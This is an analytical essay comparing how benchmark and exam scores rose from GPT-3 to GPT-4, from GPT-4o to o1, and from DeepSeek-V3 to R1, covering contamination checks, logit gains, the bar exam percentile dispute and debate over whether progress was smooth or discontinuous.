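Comparing GPT-3 with specially trained models is a demanding test. On TriviaQA, GPT-3 had 64 worked examples and could not look anything up, while the previous leader was a fine-tuned system that searched 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 saw 32 examples per task and slightly outscored BERT-Large, a well-known 2018 model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this ability to do tasks from a few examples, mostly absent in GPT-2, as the surprise. It lists SuperGLUE and SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, among the tasks where specially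 trained models kept their lead.

Some of GPT-3's scores were poor even by the standards of older systems. On QuAC, a set of student-teacher dialogues, it scored 13 points below a baseline built on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. On the official WiC test it got 49.4%, no better than chance, and Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings without success. They suspected that GPT-3 was generally weak at comparing two pieces of text, because WiC, ANLI and two other SuperGLUE tasks with disappointing scores all require it. If they were right, the four low scores share a cause and shouldn't count as separate failures.

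The number of improved tests depends on which smaller version of GPT-3 is the baseline. The largest earlier non-sparse model had 17 billion parameters, so the 13-billion-parameter version is a better guide than the 1.3-billion one to what was possible just before GPT-3. Compared with that version, GPT-3 scored more than 3 points higher on 39 tests and about the same on 12. Depending on the comparison, GPT-3 can accurately be described as better on 48 of 51 tests, 39 of 51 or 5 of 35.

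### How much came from contamination

OpenAI had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug made the filter miss some overlaps, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead measured the effect of the overlaps. They marked a question as "dirty" if it shared a run of words, typically 8 to 13 long, with any training document, then scored GPT-3 again on only the clean questions. A much lower score on these would suggest that memorised text had helped.

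For most tests the difference was tiny. On LAMBADA, 43% of the questions overlapped with the training text, but the score was 86.0% on clean questions and 86.4% overall. On TriviaQA the clean score was slightly higher. PIQA is the main exception among the records. Its development-set score dropped from 82.3% to 79.3% on clean questions, about level with the previous best. LAMBADA and TriviaQA are therefore the two convincing records.

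Matching runs of words can't detect a paraphrased question, and the clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest. On DROP, a reading test that involves numbers, the score fell from 36.5 overall to 29.5 on the clean questions, but the researchers found that the matching documents contained only the source passages, not the questions or answers. On QuAC, only 38 of 7,353 questions were clean, too few to draw a conclusion from. The researchers left out several language-modelling benchmarks because nearly all of their text was in the training data.

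Contamination probably doesn't explain the broad gain over the 1.3-billion-parameter version, since both models trained on the same mixture of data. It could widen the gap only if the larger model memorised more, which is plausible but would have to show up in the clean scores. Memorisation doesn't explain the arithmetic results either. A search of the training text found 19 of the 4,000 three-digit problems, and GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a digit.

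### Smooth curves, except in arithmetic

A developer can reduce a model's prediction loss with more parameters, more data or longer training. Plotting benchmark scores against loss instead of size puts models on the same scale however they were improved. If the curves for different tests are smooth and similar, a developer who can forecast the loss can also roughly forecast the scores.

Brown and colleagues found that the GPT-3 family's loss kept following the trend from earlier, smaller models over a further hundredfold increase in computation, with at most a slight departure. Benchmark averages also rose gradually. On the 30 tests that didn't involve translation, arithmetic or scrambling, the few-shot average was about 50% at 1.3 billion parameters, 59% at 13 billion and 64% at 175 billion. The last step brought a smaller gain than the one before it, even though it multiplied the model's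 size by more.

The pattern was different in arithmetic, where the average over ten tests went from 1.7% to 14.3% and then to 49.6% at the same three sizes. On three-digit addition, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.9%, the 13-billion version 8.4% and the full model 80.4%. On one of the scrambling tasks, removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word, the score rose from 27.3% with the 13-billion version to 67.2% with the full model.

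Part of this abruptness may come from the scoring, which gives credit only if every digit is right. If a sum has three digits and the model gets each right independently, scores of 0.9%, 8.4% and 80.4% correspond to roughly 21%, 44% and 93% per digit, which is still a steep rise but much less abrupt. Tokenization may matter too. The model receives text as tokens that can cover several letters or digits, so it has to learn which characters each token contains before it can add numbers or unscramble words. A model that split numbers into single digits might have improved earlier and more gradually, though the GPT-3 experiments didn't test this.

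### The dispute over whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, argued that GPT-3 was a big step along a known curve. Text prediction had improved at a regular rate as models grew, and GPT-3 did about as well as its size implied. The 30-test average supports him, since it shows no unusual change at 175 billion parameters. The later step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in METR's time horizons also fits a steady trend.

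Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that nobody had predicted the particular abilities. If people can connect the loss to the abilities only after seeing them, a smooth loss curve does little to help predict what the next model will do. Three-digit addition supports his objection, because someone who knew GPT-3's loss in advance could not have predicted its 80% accuracy from that.

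The 13-billion-parameter version already got about half of two-digit sums right, up from 12% at 6.7 billion, so someone with those results could have expected larger models to manage harder sums. But that forecast would have been based on early signs of the ability, not on the loss. Explanations based on digits and tokens are also much easier to produce afterwards. Christiano's argument therefore holds up well for the average of many tests but poorly for individual tests, and the reverse is true of Yudkowsky's.

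GPT-3 lowered the best zero-shot perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an old collection of text, from 35.8 to 20.5. Perplexity is another way of expressing prediction loss, and a perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The writer Gwern Branwen argued that this improvement had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered, because people cared about its ability to pick up new tasks from a prompt, which perplexity doesn't measure.

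The objection is strongest for rare abilities. Loss is an average over all the text, and arithmetic makes up a tiny part of it, so a model could learn to add while its loss barely changed. Perplexity does track performance across many ordinary language tasks, as a measure of general progress should. That makes it a reasonable guide to whether a broad gain is coming, but a poor guide to which new abilities will come with it.

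The timing of GPT-3 was still surprising, because it came about six months earlier than past growth in model size suggested. The largest non-sparse language models grew from about 100 million parameters in June 2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or 170-fold in 20 months. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would have taken about nine months, but OpenAI published GPT-3 after three. This estimate is crude because it uses only two endpoints and ignores training data.

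## GPT-4: gains across exams, languages and standard benchmarks

OpenAI did not publish test scores for smaller GPT-4 models, so outsiders can't compare results by model size as they can with GPT-3. The obvious baseline is GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched less than four months before GPT-4. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 on all of the academic benchmarks in the technical report and most of the exams. The main exceptions were three exams in writing and literature.

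### Exam results in eight fields

OpenAI gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 exams written for people and reported the results in a table of 34 rows. When given images as well as text, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 on 26 rows, the same on 7 and lower on 1. The counts by field are as follows.

| Field | Rows | Up | Level | Down | Example (GPT-3.5 to GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | LSAT, 149 to 163 |
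| Mathematics and statistics | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 | AP Calculus BC, grade 1 to 4 |
| Science and medicine | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 | Biology olympiad semifinal, 43 to 87 out of 150 |
| History, art and social science | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | AP Macroeconomics, grade 2 to 5 |
| Reading and vocabulary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | GRE Verbal, 154 to 169 |
| Writing and literature | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | GRE Writing, 4 to 4 |
| Programming | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Leetcode (easy), 12 to 31 out of 41 |
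| Wine | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | Advanced Sommelier, 46% to 77% |

Fifteen of the rows are Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit and which are graded from 1 to 5. Three of the seven ties are AP exams (Art History, Environmental Science and Psychology) on which GPT-3.5 already had a 5, so the grade could not rise. AP World History stayed at 4. The other three ties are GRE Writing and the two AP English exams.

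GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 only on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, where it got 30 points out of 150 and GPT-3.5 got 36. Each of the 25 questions is worth 6 points, so the difference is one question, and it disappears when GPT-4 works from text alone. GPT-4's text-only results are a fairer comparison because GPT-3.5 can't process images. When a multiple-choice question included an image, OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 only a meaningless file name. On the text-only basis, scores rose in 24 rows, stayed level in 10 and fell in none.

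Most of these exams have their own scales, which don't convert to logits. Seven rows give the share of questions or problems solved, with both models above zero. Their logit gains range from 0.81 on a chemistry olympiad exam to 2.01 on the easy Leetcode programming problems, with a median of 1.16 and a participation ratio of 0.92. The high ratio partly reflects scores on related tests rising together, since three of the seven are wine exams and two are Leetcode sets.

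A few of the gains mean little. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard Leetcode problems and GPT-3.5 solved none, a difference that could be due to chance. On Codeforces, GPT-4's rating of 392 was higher than GPT-3.5's 260, but both ratings are in the bottom 5% of human competitors.

GPT-4's exam scores seem to have come mainly from pretraining. OpenAI tested the model on the multiple-choice sections before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. However, on TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers are popular misconceptions, the pretrained model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with the later training.

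### The bar exam correction

The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers used by many American states. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, which OpenAI put at about the 90th percentile of test-takers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213, at about the 10th. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted the score for the sake of argument and examined the basis for the percentile.

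The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The 90th percentile roughly matches an Illinois chart for a February exam, but most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. On a July chart, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez also estimated the distribution of first-time candidates' scores from official averages and pass rates. Their average score is about 288, only 10 points below GPT-4's.

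| Comparison group | GPT-3.5, whole exam | GPT-4, whole exam | GPT-4, multiple choice | GPT-4, essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 1st | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 2nd | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 0th | 45th | 69th | 15th |

He also questioned the essay score. The researchers who ran the exam had graded GPT-4's essays against sample answers from Maryland instead of the official rubric, and they had no training as bar examiners. When he repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 got 75.6% correct, close to the original 75.7%. Its score varied with the prompt, from 70.9% with a bare instruction to 79.5% with worked examples. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers reject his conclusion about the percentile.

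His correction changes GPT-4's standing among lawyers a good deal, but not the breadth of the gain. The bar exam is still one of the tests that improved, and the multiple-choice half alone rose from the 6th to the 79th percentile of first-time candidates. If anything, the correction makes the exam gains look more even. OpenAI's percentiles imply a rise of 80 percentile points on the bar exam, more than on any other test. Against first-time candidates, the rise is 60 points, less than the 68 on the biology olympiad semifinal, where GPT-4 went from the 31st percentile to the 99th.

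### Writing and literature

In the week of GPT-4's release, Capelouto (2023) reported in *Here’s how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* that the model had not improved on either AP English exam or on GRE Writing. He quoted Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI, who concluded that the model was "incapable of abstract creativity".

Eight essays are too little evidence for that. GPT-4 wrote two for the GRE and three for each AP English exam, with one attempt at each. One or two hired graders marked them. The grades are also coarse. Both models got a 2 in AP English Language, which covers everyone from the 14th to the 44th percentile, so GPT-4 could have written noticeably better essays and still received a 2.

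The AP English exams test reading as well as writing, with multiple-choice questions about passages of prose and poetry. GPT-4 got only 53% of these questions right in English Language, so part of its weakness was in analysing how a text works.

GPT-4's essays in other subjects did well. The same kind of graders gave it full marks for the written part of AP Art History, 95% in US History and 91% in World History, but only 53% in English Language and 39% in English Literature. On the bar exam, where essays are half the score, Martínez puts GPT-3.5's essays at the bottom of the range for first-time candidates and GPT-4's at the 42nd percentile, although that depends on the grading he criticises. The gains apparently extended to essays that require subject knowledge, but they were small or absent where graders judged literary analysis or the quality of the argument and prose.

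### Seven academic benchmarks

The second set of results comes from benchmarks closer to those used for GPT-3. OpenAI published the scores below but not the logit gains, which are calculated from those scores using the formula. ARC here is a set of school science questions, unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 70.0% | 86.4% | 1.00 |
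| HellaSwag | Common sense about everyday events | 85.5% | 95.3% | 1.24 |
| ARC | School science | 85.2% | 96.3% | 1.51 |
| WinoGrande | What a pronoun refers to | 81.6% | 87.5% | 0.46 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 48.1% | 67.0% | 0.78 |
| DROP | Reading that involves numbers | 64.1 | 80.9 | 0.86 |
| GSM-8K | School mathematics problems | 57.1% | 92.0% | 2.16 |

All seven scores rose by more than 3 points. The median logit gain is 1.00, so on the benchmark with the median gain, GPT-4's odds of a right answer were about 2.7 times GPT-3.5's. The participation ratio is 0.83, as if nearly six of the seven benchmarks had improved equally and the rest not at all. Correcting the four multiple-choice tests for guessing raises it only to 0.85. Programming gained less than common sense or school science, although it is often named as an area where AI improves fastest.

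The largest gain, on GSM-8K, is the least trustworthy. OpenAI mixed part of the benchmark's training questions into GPT-4's pretraining data, and it prompted GPT-4, but not GPT-3.5, to write out its reasoning before answering. OpenAI advises readers to treat the result as between a few-shot score and the score of a model tuned for the benchmark. Leaving GSM-8K out lowers the median gain to 0.93 and raises the participation ratio to 0.89.

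*Chain-of-Thought Hub*, an outside test by Fu, Ou and colleagues (2023), gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same kind of worked reasoning examples as GPT-4. This model, the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers, scored 74.9% on GSM-8K. Against that baseline, GPT-4's gain on GSM-8K falls from 2.16 to 1.35, less than its gain on ARC, and the participation ratio for all seven benchmarks is 0.90. More than a third of the apparent gain on GSM-8K therefore came from the prompt, and the practice questions may account for some of the rest.

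The choice of tests limits how well these figures measure breadth. GPT-3.5 scored between 48% and 86% on all seven benchmarks, which left room for a gain to show but gave little evidence about performance on much harder problems. Later researchers can't easily fill that gap. Epoch AI found no scores for the original March 2023 model on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, or on the hardest level of the MATH contest problems, so it had to use a version from June. Two of the original benchmarks have since become too easy to be useful, with OpenAI's o3 reaching 93% on MMLU and its smaller o4-mini 99% on HumanEval by 2025.

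### Other languages and ordinary requests

OpenAI machine-translated MMLU into other languages and tested GPT-4 on the translated questions. In 24 of the 26 languages tested, GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had scored in English. These included Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, which have relatively little text on the web. The translations sometimes lost information, which would have lowered the scores, but some left proper names in English, which may have raised them.

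The questions are the same in all 24 languages, so the results aren't 24 separate gains. OpenAI also published no GPT-3.5 scores in these languages, so the comparison shows that GPT-4 passed a high threshold in most of them, but not how much it had improved in any.

Other researchers have compared the two generations outside English. On C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exams in 52 subjects, Fu and colleagues measured 54.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 68.7% for GPT-4. *TurkishMMLU* (2024) includes results for GPT-4 Turbo, a later version than the March 2023 release, on Turkish questions at three levels of difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo by 16, 22 and 26 points as the questions got harder. In logits, the three gains are nearly identical, at 0.97, 1.05 and 1.08.

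Results on abstract puzzles were more mixed. *Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) reports accuracy on eight sets of questions when the models wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 Turbo on six, by 5 to 38 points, and worse on two, by about 4 points each. OpenAI didn't choose these tests, and GPT-4 improved on a smaller share of them than of the tests in OpenAI's own tables.

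OpenAI also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts from users of ChatGPT and its developer service. Human raters compared one answer from each model, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI did not break this figure down by type of request, so GPT-4 could have had a large advantage on some types and none on others. On OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy, GPT-4 scored 19 points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 overall and improved in all nine categories.

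### Compared with other companies' models

The GPT-4 technical report compares GPT-4 not only with GPT-3.5 but also with the best few-shot result from any outside language model and the best result from any outside system, including systems tuned for the particular benchmark. Without these comparisons, an improvement over GPT-3.5 could mean only that OpenAI had caught up with its competitors.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 | Best outside model, few-shot | GPT-4's logit gain over it | Best outside system, tuning allowed |
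|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.4% | 70.7% | 0.97 | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | 84.2% | 1.34 | 85.6% |
| ARC | 96.3% | 85.2% | 1.51 | 86.5% |
| WinoGrande | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.20 | 85.1% |
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 26.2% | 1.74 | 65.8% |
| DROP | 80.9 | 70.8 | 0.56 | 88.4 |
| GSM-8K | 92.0% | 58.8% | 2.09 | 87.3% |

GPT-4 beat the best outside few-shot model on all seven benchmarks. The median logit gain is 1.34 and the participation ratio is 0.79, so the improvement looks somewhat larger and slightly less even than it does against GPT-3.5. The gain on WinoGrande is within the 3-point margin for a flat result. It isn't surprising that the two comparisons are similar, because GPT-3.5 was close to the state of the art. It was within 4 points of the best outside model on five of the seven benchmarks, 7 points behind on DROP and 22 points ahead on HumanEval.

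GPT-4 also beat the tuned systems on every benchmark except DROP. GPT-3 had beaten the best earlier result on only 5 of 35 tests, so it was new in 2023 for a general model to overtake specialised ones on nearly every benchmark. However, OpenAI chose the seven benchmarks for GPT-4, which are a much smaller sample than 35, and the lead on HumanEval amounts to two problems out of 164.

Competitors closed part of the gap within two months. In May 2023, Fu and colleagues judged Anthropic's Claude v1.3 and Google's PaLM 2 comparable to GPT-4 but slightly worse. They list PaLM 2 at 78.3% on MMLU, which halved GPT-4's lead on that benchmark, and Claude at 81.8% on GSM-8K, which cut the lead there by more than two-thirds. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey of language models, puts PaLM 2 slightly ahead of GPT-4 on WinoGrande and DROP but far behind on HellaSwag, where PaLM 2 scored 86.8%.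 It warns that Google and OpenAI presented their results differently and that Google chose its comparisons selectively.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-4 from 16 December 2022, almost three months before the model's release, on the biology olympiad. GPT-4's lead over competitors at release therefore reflected the wait before publication as well as a technical advance. The model still stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year.

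### Contamination checks

OpenAI checked for exam questions in the pretraining data by searching for exact matches to three random 50-character strings from each question. It then rescored GPT-4 without the matching questions and reported the lower score for each exam.

The overlap ranged from none on the bar exam and the Leetcode problems to 39% on the LSAT and 100% on GRE Writing, and it had little connection with the gains. GPT-4 improved greatly on the bar exam and on Leetcode, and counting only the questions without overlap would have raised its LSAT score from 163 to 169. It did not improve on the three exams with the most overlap, GRE Writing and the two AP English exams, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, since having seen an essay question before helps little in writing the essay.

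The academic benchmarks overlapped little with the training data, except for DROP (about 21%) and HumanEval (25%). GPT-4's DROP score was no lower on questions without overlap. Its HumanEval score fell from 67.0% to 65.6% on such questions, just below the best tuned system's 65.8%. GPT-4's record on HumanEval is therefore doubtful, but most of its gain over GPT-3.5 remains. For HellaSwag, OpenAI used a private set of questions.

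This kind of matching misses reworded questions, as it did with GPT-3, and OpenAI did not search the much smaller dataset it used for human feedback. Some scores may therefore be inflated, but the checks make it unlikely that copied questions explain gains in so many fields.

OpenAI left BIG-bench, a large and deliberately varied collection of tasks, out of its GPT-4 results after finding that parts of it had accidentally entered the training data. This removed one of the best available tests of how broad the gains were.

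### How predictable the gains were

OpenAI's success in forecasting parts of GPT-4's performance is the main argument that the release followed a steady trend. The company fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the computation used in training, and c is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c as C grows. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was accurate.

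For HumanEval, OpenAI found that the average logarithm of the pass rate also followed a power law, approaching zero as compute increased. It excluded the 15 hardest problems, split the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as accurate for most of the others, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

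Steady progress along a power law of this kind can look like a leap. Suppose a model's typical pass rate is 14%, which corresponds to an average natural logarithm of about −2, and each tenfold increase in computation halves that logarithm. Three such increases raise the pass rate to 37%, 61% and then 78%. If a developer released only the first and third models, the pass rate would appear to jump from 14% to 61%, although both models are exactly on the curve.

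However, the forecasts cover far fewer subjects than the gains. Both predictions concern programming, since OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code and HumanEval consists of Python problems. OpenAI reported no advance predictions for any exam, including those in law, medicine and history. A smooth trend in those subjects is plausible because all the scores come from one network, but these experiments didn't test it.

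A forecast from smaller models could have failed on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model judges whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds, when the outcome went against them. Before GPT-4, larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. Extending that trend would have meant an even lower score for GPT-4, but its accuracy rose sharply. OpenAI cites the task as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

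GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a far larger gain than either of the two between successive GPT-3.5 models. Fu and colleagues list those models' scores as 60.0% for text-davinci-002, 64.6% for text-davinci-003 and 67.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the GPT-3.5 models were largely refinements of one pretrained base, which had already scored 64.5%, while GPT-4 came from a new pretraining run. If performance rose smoothly with computation, we would expect small gains from refinements and a large one from the next pretraining run. The scores also fit the steady trend that Epoch AI found in METR's time horizons.

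## The first reasoning models: large gains in mathematics, smaller ones elsewhere

OpenAI published its first results for o1 in September 2024, four months after it released GPT-4o, the general model it used as the baseline. The gap between ChatGPT and GPT-4 was about as short. Like GPT-4, o1 outscored its predecessor on every academic benchmark in its release table, but its gains were much less even. Its largest logit gain on those benchmarks was at least seven times its smallest, compared with under five times for GPT-4.

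### o1 against GPT-4o

For six of the benchmarks it listed, OpenAI reported the percentage of questions answered correctly with one attempt per question. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school mathematics students. MMMU contains college-level questions about images in many subjects, and MathVista contains mathematical questions about charts and figures. The last column shows the result of applying the logit formula to OpenAI's scores.

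| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-4o | o1 | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Hard contest mathematics | 9.3% | 74.4% | 3.34 |
| MATH | Contest mathematics | 60.3% | 94.8% | 2.49 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 50.6% | 77.3% | 1.20 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 63.8% | 73.9% | 0.47 |
| MMMU | College subjects with images | 69.1% | 78.2% | 0.47 |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 88.0% | 90.8% | 0.30 |

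The odds of a correct answer rose 28-fold on AIME and by about a third on MMLU. The participation ratio is 0.59 (equivalent to about three and a half of the six benchmarks), compared with 0.83 for GPT-4. The median gain is 0.84, not far below GPT-4's 1.00, but it drops to 0.47 without the two contest-mathematics tests. MathVista also tests mathematics, and it gained no more than MMMU did, so the subject alone doesn't determine how much a score rose.

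The MMLU row probably contains a mistake. OpenAI's table gives o1-preview 92.3% and the full o1 90.8%, which would mean the preview did better than the full model. The *o1 System Card*, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) published in December, reverses the two scores. If o1 scored 92.3%, its gain on MMLU is 0.49 and the participation ratio is 0.61, so the correction makes little difference.

Programming appears in the table only as a Codeforces rating, which rose from 808 to 1,673, or from the 11th percentile of human competitors to the 89th. The improvement was very large, but the participation ratio excludes it because ratings have no logit.

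o1-preview, the version customers could use in September, scored 44.6% on AIME, 85.5% on MATH and 73.3% on GPQA Diamond. Its logit gains over GPT-4o were 2.06, 1.36 and 0.99, which were smaller than o1's but in the same order across the three benchmarks.

OpenAI ran o1 with the maximum amount of thinking, so some of its advantage could have come from extra computation. But extra attempts helped GPT-4o very little. Its AIME score rose from 9.3% to 13.4% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports a similar result on other contest problems, where GPT-4o barely improved with 16 attempts per problem, even though it used more text in total than R1.

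### Programming and reading

The same paper gives a wider comparison, with nine percentage scores for both GPT-4o and the December version of o1. o1 scored higher on all nine. The median logit gain is 1.14 and the participation ratio is 0.63, close to the result from OpenAI's own table. The comparison is a little rough because DeepSeek ran GPT-4o itself but copied o1's scores from OpenAI's reports.

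Gains in programming varied widely. They were 2.13 on Aider, a set of code-editing exercises, and 1.26 on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent contest-style problems. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real faults in existing software, the gain was only 0.41, from 38.8% to 48.9%. Even that may be too high, because the OpenAI system card reports 40.9% for o1. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI tested an earlier version. The newsletter writer thezvi concluded in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that most of the card's results were not for the final model.

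MMLU and DROP, the reading test that involves numbers, also appear in GPT-4's release table, so GPT-4's gains can be compared directly with o1's. GPT-4 gained 1.00 logits on MMLU and 0.86 on DROP over GPT-3.5. By DeepSeek's figures, o1 gained 0.50 and 0.58 over GPT-4o. GPT-4o's scores left less room for improvement, but the logit scale partly adjusts for that, and o1's gains were still smaller on both of these general tests.

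### Physics, chemistry and biology

GPQA Diamond has questions in three sciences, and OpenAI reported each separately. The gains differ almost as much as those between whole benchmarks.

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.17 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 1.00 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o was about equally good at physics and biology, so a ceiling effect can't explain why the gain in physics was six times the gain in biology. The physics gain is close to the gain on MATH, while the biology gain is in the range of those on MMLU and the image tests.

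The biology result is weak evidence, though, because the test seems to contain only 19 biology questions, against 86 in physics and 93 in chemistry. OpenAI's majority-vote scores in biology are 63.2% for GPT-4o, 73.7% for o1-preview and 68.4% for o1, which match 12, 14 and 13 correct answers out of 19. The contrast between physics and chemistry is stronger evidence because it is based on many more questions.

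### Wide in count, concentrated in size

o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 MMLU subjects, which include law, history and philosophy as well as the sciences. If each subject were a coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would occur about twice in ten trillion tries. The subjects aren't independent, but chance is still not a serious explanation. On this evidence, o1 improved nearly everywhere.

The gains differed greatly in size, however. According to the system card's figures, o1 made about a third fewer mistakes than GPT-4o on MMLU as a whole and 72% fewer on AIME. It raised almost every score a little and a few enormously. Its gains were broad if measured by the number of scores that rose, but most of the total gain was in mathematics.

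Results in other languages also show a small, even gain. OpenAI hired professional translators to translate MMLU into 14 languages; for GPT-4, it had used machine translation. o1 scored higher than GPT-4o in all 14 and in English. The gain was 3.6 points in English and 13.4 in Yoruba, GPT-4o's weakest language, but in logits all 15 gains lie between 0.42 and 0.63. As with GPT-4's translated questions, these are not separate gains, but they show that the small gain on MMLU was not confined to English.

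### Facts, instructions and writing

Factual recall improved modestly from GPT-4o to o1. In the system card, the score on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, rose from 38% to 47%, a logit gain of 0.37. On PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of facts about people, it rose from 50% to 55%. The smaller o1-mini was much better than GPT-4o-mini at mathematics but scored lower on both factual tests, with 7% against 9% on SimpleQA and 20% against 28% on PersonQA.

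On SimpleQA, the hallucination rate (how often a model gives a false answer) fell from 61% for GPT-4o to 44% for o1. Correct and false answers add up to 99% for GPT-4o and 91% for o1, so about half of the fall seems to come from more correct answers and the other half from o1 leaving more questions unanswered.

One score, on the social bias test BBQ, dropped steeply and then recovered. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information to answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". GPT-4o got 97% of those right, but o1-preview got 63% because it tended to pick a person anyway. The full o1 got 96%.

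OpenAI also tested which instruction a model follows when two conflict, for example when a developer forbids giving away the answer to an exercise and the user asks for it. o1 did better than GPT-4o on eight of the nine tests and worse on one. OpenAI had trained o1 on such conflicts, so much of the gain may come from that training rather than from better reasoning.

The evidence on writing comes from OpenAI's comparison, in which human raters did not prefer o1-preview on some language tasks. *Reasoning Model Evaluations*, a website that collects tests of o1, identifies these tasks as personal writing and text editing. For each difficult, open-ended prompt, the raters saw one anonymous answer from each model. OpenAI showed the win rates only in a chart and didn't say how many prompts it used, so the size of any deficit is uncertain. GPT-4 hadn't improved on its writing and literature exams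 either.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

OpenAI's comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning training. The company hasn't said whether o1 and GPT-4o share a base model, and the o1 system card lists reasoning data and scientific literature as key parts of the model's training data. Some of the gain in physics could therefore come from different pretraining.

Comparing two of DeepSeek's models avoids this problem. R1 and V3, the company's general chat model, both start from the same published base, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so any difference between them comes from later training. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper gives both models' scores on 19 tests scored as percentages. The table groups the tests by kind and averages the scores and logit gains within each group.

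| Kind of test | Tests | V3 | R1 | Average logit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 3 | 57.5 | 85.3 | 1.59 |
| Contest-style programming | 1 | 36.2 | 65.9 | 1.23 |
| Open-ended requests, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 0.91 |
| Difficult science questions | 1 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 0.55 |
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 4 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 0.45 |
| Reading and pronouns | 3 | 85.3 | 89.2 | 0.29 |
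| Software engineering | 2 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 0.22 |
| Short factual questions | 2 | 46.5 | 46.9 | 0.04 |
| Following format instructions | 1 | 86.1 | 83.3 | −0.22 |

R1 scored higher on 17 of the 19 benchmarks and lower on two. With a 3-point margin for counting a score as flat, 14 rose, four stayed flat and one fell. The median logit gain is 0.51, and the participation ratio is 0.53, or 0.51 if each of the nine kinds of benchmark counts once. R1's Codeforces rating, which the table leaves out, rose from 1,134 to 2,029, a slightly larger gain than o1's.

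R1's gains follow mostly the same order as o1's, but with general pretraining held constant. Mathematics and contest programming improved most, science and general knowledge improved less, and factual recall hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, R1 improved in every subject area, most of all in those such as mathematics and physics. DeepSeek says it was surprised that the humanities and social sciences improved too.

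Mistakes in the answer key may hide some of the gain in general knowledge. R1's logit gain is 0.25 on the original MMLU and 0.47 on MMLU-Redux, a sample of MMLU questions whose answers researchers rechecked.

R1 also made a large gain on open-ended requests, so the improvement was not limited to mathematics and code. This gain was measured on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which GPT-4 Turbo chooses between two answers to a user's request. R1's lead over V3 came from its final round of training, which rewarded answers that people would find helpful, rather than from its reasoning training. On AlpacaEval, V3 scored 70.0%, while an intermediate version of R1 scored only 55.8% after the main round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and 62.1% after fine-tuning on mixed data. The final round raised R1's score to 87.6%. DeepSeek had also built the training data for the helpfulness reward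 with the Arena-Hard prompt format, so R1 had in effect been trained for this kind of judging.

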